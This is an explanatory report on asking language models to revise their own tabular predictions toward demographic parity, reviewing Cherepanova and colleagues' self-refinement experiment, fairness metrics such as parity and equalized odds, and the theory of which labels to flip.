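# Asking a language model to correct its own predictions for group fairness

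## Predicting from tables with a language model, and what parity means

In machine learning, group fairness means that a predictor treats groups of people alike by some statistical measure. The data is usually a table with one row per person and one column per fact about them, and the predictor guesses an outcome, such as whether the person will repay a loan. Predictors often make favourable guesses at a higher rate for one group than for another. Researchers have devised many corrections, most of them for conventional statistical models.

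Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can make the same predictions, and they take instructions in plain words. A user can therefore give a model a batch of records, have it label each person, and then tell it to compare the groups and change some labels until the rates are close. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposed this procedure, called self-refinement, as one of four ways to make a language model's predictions fairer. The paper was published at a conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2025.

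### From a table row to a label

A language model reads text, so each table row must first be converted to text. Cherepanova and colleagues replace codes with words (gender = 1 becomes gender = male), then join the column names and values into one string. For example, one record in Adult, a widely used table of American incomes, describes a divorced 38-year-old man who finished high school, works 40 hours a week in craft and repair for a private employer, and has no capital gains or losses. In the prompt, his record becomes a line of pairs such as "age: 38; occupation: Craft-repair".

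Above that line, the prompt has an instruction to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year and a paragraph of guidance. According to the guidance, high earners tend to have more education, managerial or specialist jobs, a spouse and longer hours, while low earners tend to have a high-school education and clerical or craft jobs. The question and the two permitted answers are below the line. Based on this guidance, the man looks like a low earner, though his hours are ordinary and nothing in the record settles it.

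The guidance substitutes for a practitioner's knowledge of the task. Cherepanova and colleagues produced it by clustering the training part of each dataset into typical cases and having GPT-4 turn the result into a readable paragraph. The prompt therefore includes some information from the training data, even though it contains no labelled examples.

A program can get the label from the model's written answer or from the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer. In *TabLLM*, Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022) used the probabilities. They wrote rows as short sentences ("The age is 42."), asked a yes-or-no question, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This gives a score between 0 and 1, which shows how close the decision was. A written answer gives only the label, which is all Cherepanova and colleagues took from closed commercial models.

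### Why use a language model for this at all

The reason is a shortage of labelled data, meaning records whose true outcome is already known. A conventional method learns only from such records. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about jobs, schooling and pay, so it can make predictions without any labelled records. Hegselmann and colleagues measured how well this works using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is random guessing, 1 is perfect). With no labelled examples, an 11-billion-parameter model called T0 reached 0.84 on Adult. XGBoost, a standard method built from decision trees, needed 128 labelled examples to match that score. On German Credit, a table of bank customers, the same T0 model reached only 0.53.

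In more recent results, language models have an advantage only when there are a handful of labelled examples. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) found that on simpler datasets, mid-sized language models with no examples roughly matched a specialised table model given 16. Much of this performance came from the wording of the prompt. Including real column names and a task description raised AUC by 0.103 for GPT-4o-mini and by 0.137 for Qwen3-14B. *TabICLv2* (2026) compares a specialised table model with Claude Opus 4.6 and three Qwen models on nine datasets. The language models kept up at 8 labelled examples and fell behind from 16 onward.

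Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) are even more pessimistic in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They put labelled training rows in the prompt, replaced the original columns with random mixtures of them, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 got worse as the number of columns grew. By about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the more common label. But the mixed columns had no meaning, so the model could not use what it knew about education or occupation. The fairness tests discussed here use nine or ten columns with understandable names, so I expect the result to carry over only in part.

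Self-refinement requires a whole batch of people in one prompt, and labelling many at once might make each label less accurate. In a side experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki split their test sets into halves and quarters, and accuracy barely changed (64.3% for the whole set, 63.1% for quarters).

So the case for a language model is strongest when labels are very scarce and the columns are meaningful, but its predictions may still be unfair. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, when labelling table rows without examples, showed marked social biases and made less fair predictions than conventional methods such as random forests.

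### The four datasets

Cherepanova and colleagues work with four public tables and treat gender as the protected attribute in all of them.

| Dataset | Positive label | Full table | Columns kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 people, US survey of 1994 | 10 |
| German Credit | Good credit risk | 1,000 bank customers | 9 |
| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 working people over 16, US survey of 2018 | 10 |
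| ACS Coverage | Has public health insurance | 1,138,289 people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, same survey | 10 |

The two ACS tasks used data from New York State only. Each test set had 1,000 people, except for German Credit, where it was half the rows. This report calls the positive label "favourable" throughout, although the word fits some labels only loosely. For example, a prediction that someone has public insurance is not obviously good news for that person.

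In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the Adult table back to its census source and found that its $50,000 threshold was the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994 but the 89th among women, so only about one woman in nine earned more. They built the two ACS tasks as part of a replacement suite, and kept the $50,000 threshold in ACS Income so that it could stand in for Adult.

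Adult is also old and famous enough that models may have seen it in training. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised parts of many popular tables. It found no sign that they could recall randomly chosen rows of Adult, which makes it less likely that they predict by simply recalling the answer.

### Selection rates and parity

Suppose a batch holds 24 men and 16 women, and the model predicts a high income for 12 of the men and 4 of the women. The share of a group that receives the favourable prediction is its selection rate: here 12/24 = 0.50 for men and 4/16 = 0.25 for women. Demographic parity is the condition that all groups have the same selection rate. In symbols, with Ŷ for the prediction and A for the group,

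P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women).

Two common measures describe how far a predictor is from parity. The parity ratio is the lowest selection rate divided by the highest, so it is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 in the example, and 1 would mean parity. The gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, which is 25 percentage points in the example. The same gap can correspond to very different ratios. Rates of 0.90 and 0.76 have a gap of 14 points and a ratio of 0.84, while rates of 0.20 and 0.06 have the same gap and a ratio of 0.3. This matters for self-refinement because Cherepanova and colleagues tell the model to act on the gap but report their results as a ratio.

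*Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness software package, warns against the common practice of treating a ratio of 0.8 as a pass mark, because the figure comes from US federal employment law and does not apply outside it.

### Equalized odds, and why it needs the truth

Parity compares predictions with group membership, both of which are in the batch, so the calculation above didn't use anyone's actual income. Cherepanova and colleagues chose parity mainly because they assume little or no labelled data.

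*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced a different condition, equalized odds, which requires each group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people who are predicted positive, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative people who are predicted positive. Both denominators count people by their true outcome, so neither rate can be computed without true labels.

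In the example, the parity ratio is 0.5 whether or not the predictions are correct. If the 12 men and 4 women are exactly the people in the batch who earn more than $50,000, the predictor is perfect. Both groups have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so equalized odds holds. If instead 8 of the women earn more than $50,000 and the same predictions find only half of them, the women's true positive rate drops to 0.5 and equalized odds fails. Moving four more women to the positive label brings parity in both cases, but it creates four errors in the first case and removes four in the second if the model picks the right women.

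Could a predictor satisfy both conditions? In general no, and *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, proves it. A short version goes as follows. Let p be the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The group's selection rate is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

If two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in p. The gap is zero only when the groups have equal p, or when TPR equals FPR, in which case the predictions carry no information about the outcome. On Adult, men and women have very different p, so an informative predictor that reaches parity there must violate equalized odds.

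Hardt and colleagues object that parity can rule out a predictor that is always right. They also object that it permits choosing qualified people carefully in one group and choosing people carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. The defence of parity is that the recorded outcomes may themselves be the problem. According to Fairlearn, the measure makes sense if the data misrepresent the world, or if they represent it correctly and the world is unjust. We cannot tell from the selection rates whether either condition holds for a given table.

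### Individual fairness

Parity and equalized odds are both about groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the person instead: people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar treatment. They make this exact with a distance d(x, y) between any two people. The predictor M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the condition is

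D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Two people who are nearly the same must have nearly the same chance of the favourable outcome.

Choosing the distance is hard because somebody has to decide which differences between people count for a loan or a job. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying such a metric is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They also show by example that a predictor can satisfy parity and still be blatantly unfair to individuals. Self-refinement, by design, changes one woman's label and leaves a nearly identical person's label alone, which is a small instance of the conflict between parity and fairness to individuals.

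### Correcting predictions after the fact

Post-processing changes a predictor's outputs to meet a fairness condition, without retraining the predictor. It suits commercial language models because it doesn't require access to their internals. The standard form, which Hardt and colleagues set out, is a rule that takes a person's score and group and returns a new label, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. *Classification* notes the common objection that such a rule uses group membership openly.

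Self-refinement is post-processing in which the language model, instead of a rule, adjusts the predictions. The model has the full records but often no numerical scores, and it must decide whose predictions to change.

It does this through chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the model can use an early count later. The single-record prompt for Adult puts the answer before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have shaped the label.

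The procedure also resembles intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback on whether the answer was right. Unlike in the general case, the model can check its progress by computing the selection rates. But even when a batch reaches parity, the model can't check whether the labels it changed are now correct.

To do this well, a model needs three skills. It has to find the people close to the decision boundary, because changing their labels is least likely to be a mistake. It has to compute the group rates correctly by counting men, women and positive labels across dozens of records. And it has to change the right number of labels. In the batch of 40, changing four women's labels to positive brings both rates to 0.50, while changing eight would raise the women's rate to 0.75 and reverse the disparity.

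## The direct test: two models, four datasets

Cherepanova and colleagues tested self-refinement on all four datasets with two language models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. It brought men and women closer to parity in six of the eight model-dataset combinations and lowered accuracy in seven. The experiment takes up a few paragraphs and one table in a paper that is mostly about other methods. The same numbers appear in the workshop paper and preprint of late 2024 and in the later conference version.

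### How the procedure runs

The model first receives the task guidance and labels a batch of 40 people. It then computes the two selection rates and changes some labels if the rates are too far apart. Cherepanova and colleagues used the true outcomes only afterwards, to score the result.

The example prompt for the second stage is two sentences long. One asks the model to compute the proportion of positive labels for males and females. The other tells it to "slightly change your predictions to make them more fair" if there is "a big difference" between the groups. The model answers with a list that gives one label for each numbered individual.

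According to the paper's main text, the model should adjust its predictions only when the difference in positive rates exceeds 15%, presumably meaning 15 percentage points. The example prompt doesn't include this threshold, so the prompts used in the actual runs probably had wording that the paper doesn't show.

Neither the prompt nor the text specifies how far the model should reduce the gap. In the batch from the previous section, 12 of 24 men and 4 of 16 women have positive labels. That is a gap of 25 points, so the model should act. Changing two women's labels to positive cuts the gap to 12.5 points, which is under the threshold, and leaves a parity ratio of 0.75. Changing four women's labels to positive gives exact parity. Changing two women's labels to positive and three men's to negative also gives exact parity, with both rates at 0.375. All three are reasonable responses to the prompt,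 but they affect different people.

Each 1,000-person test set splits into 25 batches of 40. The 500-person German Credit test set would fill 12, with 20 people left over. The model works on one batch at a time and has no running total for the whole test set.

The paper calls the second model only "Claude Sonnet" and cites Anthropic's document on the Claude 3 family, which suggests Claude 3 Sonnet. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also available by the time the preprint came out, so it could have been either model.

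### Before and after

Each cell below gives the default figure first and the figure after self-refinement second. For all three measures, higher is better.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Llama 3 70B | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.89 | 0.59 → 0.89 |
| Adult | Claude Sonnet | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.74 |
| German Credit | Llama 3 70B | 0.58 → 0.56 | 0.85 → 0.92 | 0.61 → 0.78 |
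| German Credit | Claude Sonnet | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.89 → 0.66 |
| ACS Coverage | Llama 3 70B | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| ACS Coverage | Claude Sonnet | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.77 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| ACS Income | Llama 3 70B | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.92 |
| ACS Income | Claude Sonnet | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |

The large effects were all on Adult. Before refinement, women received the favourable prediction at about half the rate of men. Afterwards, Claude's rates for the two groups were almost equal and Llama's were fairly close, but accuracy fell by six or seven points. On German Credit and ACS Income, parity rose by 0.03 to 0.08 and accuracy fell by one to three points. On ACS Coverage, both models moved further from parity.

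About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a predictor that labelled everyone a low earner would be right about 76% of the time and have no gap between men and women. Both models were slightly more accurate than that before refinement and less accurate afterwards. The refined predictions could still be useful, because the constant predictor never identifies a high earner. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much useful information survived, and the paper does not report how many of the high earners each model found. In German Credit, about 70% of customers are good risks, so labelling everyone a good risk would give an accuracy of about 0.70, which neither model reached before or after refinement.

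Cherepanova and colleagues also trained a conventional baseline, the decision-tree method CatBoost, on 50 labelled people with a fairness constraint. On Adult it scored 0.76 for accuracy and 0.57 for parity, so self-refinement got much closer to parity but gave up some accuracy. On ACS Coverage, CatBoost scored 0.63 for accuracy and 0.81 for parity. Refined Llama was worse on both measures, and refined Claude was one point more accurate but well behind on parity. CatBoost is a weak baseline when trained on only 50 people, so self-refinement's poorer results against it on ACS Coverage are more informative than its better parity on Adult.

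### What happened to equalized odds

Equalized odds fell in five of the eight combinations. In discussing the results, Cherepanova and colleagues mention the drop in accuracy but not the drop in equalized odds. They do not explain how they combine the ratios for true and false positive rates into one figure, though the convention is to report the lower of the two.

On Adult, equalized odds improved for both models, probably because the default predictions gave women fewer positive labels than men at every level of true income. Giving women more positive labels would then narrow the gaps between men and women in selection rate and in both error rates.

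Claude's result on German Credit is the worst trade-off in the table. Its parity ratio rose from 0.93 to 0.97, while equalized odds fell from 0.89 to 0.66. Some of this may be noise, because the 500-person test set contains few women who are truly bad risks, so a handful of changed labels can change their false positive rate a lot. Noise is a less likely explanation on ACS Income, where both models lost 0.06 or 0.07 on equalized odds, for parity gains of 0.08 (Claude) and 0.03 (Llama).

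So self-refinement can improve one measure of group fairness while making another worse. A user who cares about error rates would not notice this from the procedure itself, because the model computes only selection rates. The experiment also checks only gender, although both ACS tables include race. Cherepanova and colleagues warn in general terms that improving fairness along one dimension could introduce or amplify other biases, but they report no figures by race, so we don't know whether the changed labels widened or narrowed racial gaps.

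### Why Adult stands apart

The 15-point threshold may explain much of the pattern. Write h for the higher of the two selection rates and r for the parity ratio. The gap between the groups is then

h × (1 − r),

which exceeds 0.15 only when h is greater than 0.15/(1 − r). Putting in the default parity ratios shows how high the leading group's selection rate would have to be for the whole test set to cross the threshold.

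| Dataset | Llama 3 70B | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32% | 30% |
| ACS Coverage | 79% | 65% |
| ACS Income | 94% | 83% |
| German Credit | 100% | impossible |

On Adult, men could easily have met the requirement. On ACS Income, a model would have to predict a high income for more than four in five members of the leading group, which is hard to believe of a model that is right three times in four. On German Credit, the gap cannot have been much over 15 points for Llama or 8 points for Claude, whatever the rates were. ACS Coverage is less clear, because everyone in that dataset has a low income and the guidance connects low income with public insurance, so the models may have labelled most people as covered.

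In at least four of the eight combinations, then, the gap across the whole test set was probably not large by the instruction's standard. The model should have corrected predictions only in batches where the gap happened to be wider, which will occur fairly often by chance with 40 people per batch. These batches favour the leading group more often than the other group, so correcting them should shrink the overall gap a little. The gains on German Credit and ACS Income are about the size this effect would produce.

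Adult is therefore the only dataset that clearly tests the procedure on the problem it was designed for. That test covers only two models, and their results before correction were nearly the same.

The same reasoning doesn't explain why ACS Coverage got worse. Women may have had the higher selection rate there. If so, a model that treated women as the disadvantaged group and raised their labels, regardless of its own count, would have widened the gap. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report which gender had the higher rate for these two models. Miscounting or overcorrection could also have produced the result.

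### How much of this could be chance

Cherepanova and colleagues give no error bars for self-refinement. They report a single figure in each cell and don't mention repeated runs, although for one of their other methods they repeated the experiment with three random seeds and plotted the spread. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the result also depends on which 40 people share a batch.

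Six improvements in eight results are weak evidence by themselves. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in eight tosses about one time in seven, and the eight results are not independent, because both models labelled the same people.

The size of the changes matters more here than the count. A seven-point fall in accuracy on Adult is about 70 additional errors among 1,000 people, and a rise in the parity ratio from 0.50 to 0.98 is far larger than chance would plausibly produce. These effects are real, but the one-point changes in accuracy on the two ACS tables may not be, because each is about ten people, and possibly fewer after rounding.

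The parity results on ACS Coverage are in between. Suppose the test set had 500 men and 500 women, with selection rates near 0.5 and 0.4. Drawing a different 1,000 people would then typically change the ratio of 0.8 by about 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 drop for each model. Comparing the same people before and after removes some of this error, but we can't calculate how much without the individual labels. Self-refinement does not seem to have helped on ACS Coverage, but it is less certain whether it did harm.

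### Which labels changed

According to the paper, the model identifies people from both groups who are near the decision boundary and flips their labels. But the example prompt doesn't mention a boundary, borderline cases, or confidence in any prediction. The word "slightly" might lead a model to pick borderline people, but it could equally be an instruction to change only a few labels.

The results can't settle whether the model selects borderline people, because Cherepanova and colleagues do not report whose labels were flipped. They also don't report how many labels changed, in which direction, or whether the model's counts were right. A test should at least compare the model's flips with the same number made at random within each group, but the experiment has no such control.

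The accuracy figures give a lower limit on the number of changed labels, because each change either creates an error or removes one. If Llama made about 70 more errors on Adult after refinement, harmful changes must have outnumbered helpful ones by about 70, so at least that many labels changed. If the model had changed only borderline predictions, those about as likely to be wrong as right, the harmful and helpful changes would have roughly cancelled out. Many of the changes were therefore probably to predictions that were not borderline. This doesn't necessarily show poor judgement, since far fewer women than men in Adult have high incomes and there may not have been enough borderline people to close the gap.

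Claude could have reached its parity ratio of 0.98 on Adult without counting carefully, because errors in different batches can cancel. If women had the higher rate in half the batches and men had it by the same margin in the other half, the overall ratio would be close to 1 even though no batch was at parity.

Claude may have overcorrected. With men at 0.40, a model that stopped once the gap fell to 15 points would leave women at 0.25, a ratio of 0.63. Batches that began under the threshold should have stayed unchanged, and on Adult most of those would still have favoured men. For the overall ratio to reach 0.98, Claude probably either pushed some batches past parity or changed batches it should have left alone, and the rates for each batch would show which.

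### What "default" means

It is also unclear how the "before" figures were produced. In both the paper's general description and its printed templates for the default setup, the model labels one person per prompt, but in self-refinement it labels 40 people at once. The "default" rows in the results table could come from either the single-person prompts or the first stage of the batch procedure. The table's caption compares "original and refined predictions", which is weak evidence for the first stage.

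The difference between the rows is the effect of the correction alone only if the default labels come from the first stage. If they come from single-person prompts, it also includes the effect of labelling people together. A model that sees 40 people at once might rank them against each other and choose differently, even when it isn't asked to be fair. Garnelo and Czarnecki's side experiment on splitting test sets is mildly reassuring about accuracy, but they did not measure selection rates by group, the relevant outcome here.

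It is also unclear whether the two stages are separate messages. If the fairness request comes before the model labels anyone, it may make the first predictions more even across groups. The first-stage labels would then not reliably show what the model would have predicted without the request. A run with batches of 40 and no fairness instruction would separate these effects, but the paper does not include one.

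### Reasoning, batch size and cost

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that self-refinement requires a model with strong reasoning abilities, but they did not test this. They assumed that analysing predictions, computing rates and adjusting labels would need a larger model, so they left out the three smaller models used in their other experiments (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B). The assumption is sensible and may well be correct, but without smaller models the experiment can't show whether they fail, or at what size between 8 and 70 billion parameters the procedure starts to work.

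After refinement, Claude was closer to parity than Llama on three of the four datasets and further from it on ACS Coverage. The two models tested differ in too many ways to attribute these results to reasoning ability.

Unlike the earlier versions, the conference version states that the method's effectiveness "largely hinges on" the batch size and the disparity threshold. This is plausible because a larger batch gives steadier rates but more people to count, and a lower threshold triggers more changes. However, the paper reports results only for batches of 40 and a threshold of 15%, and doesn't explain how the team chose these settings. If they tried several and kept the one with the best test-set results, the published figures would be somewhat too favourable.

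Cherepanova and colleagues recommend self-refinement for users with limited budgets and larger models, because the model predicts and adjusts in batches. On Adult, 25 prompts replace 1,000, and the guidance paragraph appears once per batch instead of once per person. Their preprint lists computing time for each of the other three methods, from about 35 to 120 GPU hours per model and dataset, but gives no figure for self-refinement. Self-refinement probably does save computing time, since it involves no search over prompts and no training. But the model has to write out its counting and revisions as well as the labels, and nobody has published how much time that adds.

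### No replication on newer models

As of December 2026, no known study has replicated the self-refinement experiment or tested the procedure on a model released in 2025 or 2026. This is a little surprising, because the tables are public and a run on Adult needs only 25 batches per model. Repeating the experiment and saving the labels from both stages could answer most of the questions above about counts and flips. For now, the direct evidence comes from two models that are more than two years old.

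*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on recent models. It compares eight ways of making a language model's predictions fairer, all of which choose or alter the labelled examples in the prompt. None has the model count its own labels and revise them. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and further experiments on the Adult dataset used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

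The original problem remains in these models. With no examples in the prompt and no attempt at correction, GPT-4o-mini labelled 77% of people in Adult correctly, with a gap of 26 points between men and women. GPT-5 labelled 83% correctly, and its gap was also about 26 points. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had a gap of 25 points. The better models were more accurate but had gaps of about the same size, well above the 15-point threshold. Self-refinement would therefore have something to correct. It is an open question whether these models would correct it better than Llama 3 70B did, and results for methods based on examples can't settle it.

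Li and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about favourable results in this field. Several earlier studies had used balanced test sets, with equal numbers of men and women and of positive and negative labels. When Li and colleagues switched from a balanced test set to a random one, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled. This criticism probably does not apply to the self-refinement experiment. Cherepanova and colleagues describe sampling 1,000 people and don't mention balancing them, and default parity ratios near 0.5 on Adult are to be expected from an ordinary sample.

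Other recent work on fairness in table prediction uses different methods. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a method in which models such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o make the predictions and ordinary code corrects them. *Fair-CCD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's answer as it is being produced, using differences between the model's responses under several templates that link the protected attribute to the label. Lu, Shao and Gao (2026) tested three styles of instruction and had the most success when they combined a descriptive prompt with equal numbers of examples from each demographic group.

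## Theory: which labels should be flipped, and what a small batch can show

Cherepanova and colleagues intend self-refinement to flip the labels of borderline cases, the people close to the boundary between positive and negative predictions. Researchers had the same idea for conventional predictors long before anyone tried it with a language model, and they worked out exactly which labels to flip if the predictor gives each person a reliable probability. Their answer is a useful standard for judging a language model's choices, but it assumes far more data than a batch of 40 people contains.

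### Relabelling borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, applied the idea to training data. They wanted to train a predictor on biased hiring records without copying the bias, and one of their methods, called massaging, changes some of the recorded labels before training. It starts with a ranker, a model that scores each person's probability of a positive label. The women with negative labels go into one list, highest score first, and the men with positive labels go into another, lowest score first. The top M women then become positive and the top M men become negative, where

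M = gap × (number of women × number of men) / total number of people.

Kamiran and Calders give an example with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, so the gap is 40 percentage points and M is 0.4 × 25/10 = 1. The highest-scoring rejected woman has a probability of 0.40, and the lowest-scoring hired man has 0.69. Switching those two labels leaves three hires in each group and keeps the total at six. They kept the total fixed because they wanted a method that works when places are limited, as with loans or university admissions.

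Researchers still develop methods of this kind. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025), for example, corrects training labels by combining the predictor's confidence, the similarity between records and an incentive towards parity.

Reject option classification changes predictions instead of training labels, which makes it the closest ancestor of self-refinement. AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness algorithms, traces it to a 2012 paper by Kamiran, Karim and Zhang. In an ordinary system with a reject option, the predictor declines to label uncertain cases. Here, a person's group settles the label in those cases:

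1. Compute each person's probability p of a positive outcome.
2. Choose a margin, and mark everyone whose p is within that distance of 0.5.
3. Inside this band, label every member of the disadvantaged group positive and every member of the favoured group negative.
4. Outside the band, label people positive if p is above 0.5 and negative otherwise.
5. Measure the gap between the groups. Widen the band if the gap is still too large, and narrow it if the gap has reversed.

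With a margin of 0.1, a woman at 0.42 becomes positive, a man at 0.58 becomes negative, and a woman at 0.35 stays negative. The reasoning is that bias is most likely to have decided the close cases. In AIF360, the dividing line can also move away from 0.5. By default, the software searches 100 positions for the line and 50 margins, and accepts a gap of up to 5 points in either direction. The search needs labelled data to measure each setting's accuracy.

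### What one flip costs

Suppose a person has probability p of being truly positive. A positive label is then right with probability p, and a negative label is right with probability 1 − p. Flipping the label from negative to positive changes the expected number of correct labels by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and flipping it the other way changes the number by 1 − 2p. If the original label was the more likely one, the flip therefore costs |2p − 1| of a correct label. A flip at p = 0.5 is free, one at 0.45 costs 0.1 of a correct label, and one at 0.2 costs 0.6.

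Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use the same fact to decide whose labels to flip. For any fixed number of positive labels in a group, accuracy is highest when those labels go to the people with the highest p. A predictor should therefore raise the women's selection rate by first flipping the negative-labelled woman with the highest p, and lower the men's rate by first flipping the positive-labelled man with the lowest p.

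The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 45% of people scored 0.45 must really be positive. Experiments must test whether language models have such probabilities for their own predictions. The formula also assumes that the original labels follow the probabilities, and a language model's written labels may not. If a model has labelled a woman negative although her p is 0.6, flipping her label adds 0.2 correct labels on average and also narrows the gap. So self-refinement could in principle improve both accuracy and parity if enough of the first-stage labels contradicted the probabilities in this way.

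The boundary is at 0.5 only when both kinds of error are equally bad. In a case study of American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues consider a lender for whom a bad loan costs 82/18 (about 4.6) times as much as turning away a good borrower. This lender breaks even on a person with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so the borderline cases are those near 0.82. The self-refinement prompt doesn't specify how bad each kind of error is, so the model has to treat them as equally bad or use a guessed ratio.

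### A separate cut-off for each group

The cost of a flip leads directly to the most accurate rule for demographic parity. Take n people, of whom a share π_m are men and a share π_w are women, and suppose that men have the higher selection rate. Labelling a person positive instead of negative changes accuracy by (2p − 1)/n. If the person is a man, it also widens the gap by 1/(nπ_m), and if the person is a woman, it narrows the gap by 1/(nπ_w). Now put a price λ on each unit of gap. A positive label is worth giving when its effect on accuracy outweighs the price of its effect on the gap, which happens when

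p > 1/2 + λ/(2π_m) for men, and p > 1/2 − λ/(2π_w) for women.

With λ = 0, both groups have a cut-off of 0.5. As λ rises, the men's cut-off goes up and the women's comes down, until the gap reaches the permitted size. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule of this form is the most accurate for any permitted gap.

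The cut-off moves further in the smaller group, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) also points out. In a batch of 24 men and 16 women, changing one woman's label moves the women's rate by 6.25 points, while changing one man's label moves the men's rate by 4.2 points, so flipping a woman's label is worth a larger expected loss of accuracy. If the men's cut-off is 0.60, the women's is 0.35. Reject option classification moves both cut-offs by the same distance, so in general it is optimal only when the groups are equal in size.

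If the gap is within the permitted size, the optimal rule changes nothing. Otherwise, it flips labels only until the gap reaches that size, because every further flip lowers accuracy. With a 15-point tolerance, it would reduce a larger gap to 15 points, not to zero.

More generally, Hardt and colleagues prove that for any fairness condition that depends only on true outcomes, groups and predictions, the most accurate predictor that satisfies it needs only the best available estimate of p and the person's group. So rereading the whole record helps a language model decide whom to flip only if it improves the model's estimate of p. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* also relies on the fact that, when the group is known, a parity correction needs only the model's probability for the outcome.

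If many people have exactly the same score, a cut-off at that score flips all of their labels or none. Singer and colleagues handle such ties by giving tied people the positive label with a fixed probability. They needed this because their scores came from the votes of a few annotators and took few distinct values. A language model that states its confidence in round numbers would also produce many ties.

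Kamiran and Calders ruled out separate cut-offs for their own method because such rules use group membership openly, and treated them only as an upper limit on what the method could achieve. Lipton and colleagues argue that hiding the group makes the choice of flips worse. They simulated a firm that had always hired on experience alone, where women had, on average, less experience and longer hair. They then applied a correction that used gender during training but not when making predictions. It nearly equalised the hiring rates, but by favouring long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men gained jobs. In self-refinement, the record includes gender, so the model does not need substitutes such as hair length. This does not settle whether the law permits separate cut-offs.

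Even the best flips can greatly reduce a lender's profit. In Hardt and colleagues' case study, which used about 300,000 credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups, separate cut-offs that equalised selection rates left the lender with 69.8% of its maximum profit, compared with 99.3% under a single cut-off for everyone. Lipton and colleagues, however, raised the parity ratio on the Adult data from 0.31 to 0.53 while accuracy stayed at 0.85. These results are compatible because the first flips lose almost no profit or accuracy, and each later flip loses more because it involves a person further from the decision boundary.

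### The batch of 40, worked through

In the running example, 12 of 24 men and 4 of 16 women have positive labels. Exact parity requires 1.5 times as many positive men as positive women, so only a few combinations are possible. The table shows the three that need the fewest flips, with the expected loss of accuracy if every flipped person is 0.05 from the boundary (women at 0.45, men at 0.55).

| Labels changed | Selection rate afterwards | Expected loss of accuracy |
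|---|---|---|
| 4 women up | 0.50 | 1 point |
| 2 women up, 3 men down | 0.375 | 1.25 points |
| 6 men down | 0.25 | 1.5 points |

The loss in the first row is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 of a correct label out of 40, or 1 percentage point. If the four women instead have p = 0.2, the loss is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 correct labels, or 6 percentage points. Both cases have the same number of flips and the same final selection rates. These probabilities are illustrative, so the result does not explain the accuracy losses in any experiment.

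Flipping the fewest labels does not always preserve the most expected accuracy. Suppose two of the women are at 0.45, the next two are at 0.2, and at least three men are at 0.55. Raising four women's labels now reduces expected accuracy by 3.5 points, while raising two women's labels and lowering three men's still reduces it by 1.25. A model that only raises women's labels would miss the better option.

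Kamiran and Calders also calculated the cost of flipping at random. If a predictor has accuracy a, and the flips are random among people with the same group and label, the smallest expected loss is

(2a − 1) × (smaller group's share) × (reduction in the gap).

If the predictor's accuracy is 0.78, closing the gap in this batch with random flips lowers accuracy by 0.56 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5.6 points. That is more than five times the loss from flipping the labels of women with scores of 0.45. Kamiran and Calders compared the two approaches on US census income data with three kinds of predictor, and choosing flips by score did considerably better than choosing them at random.

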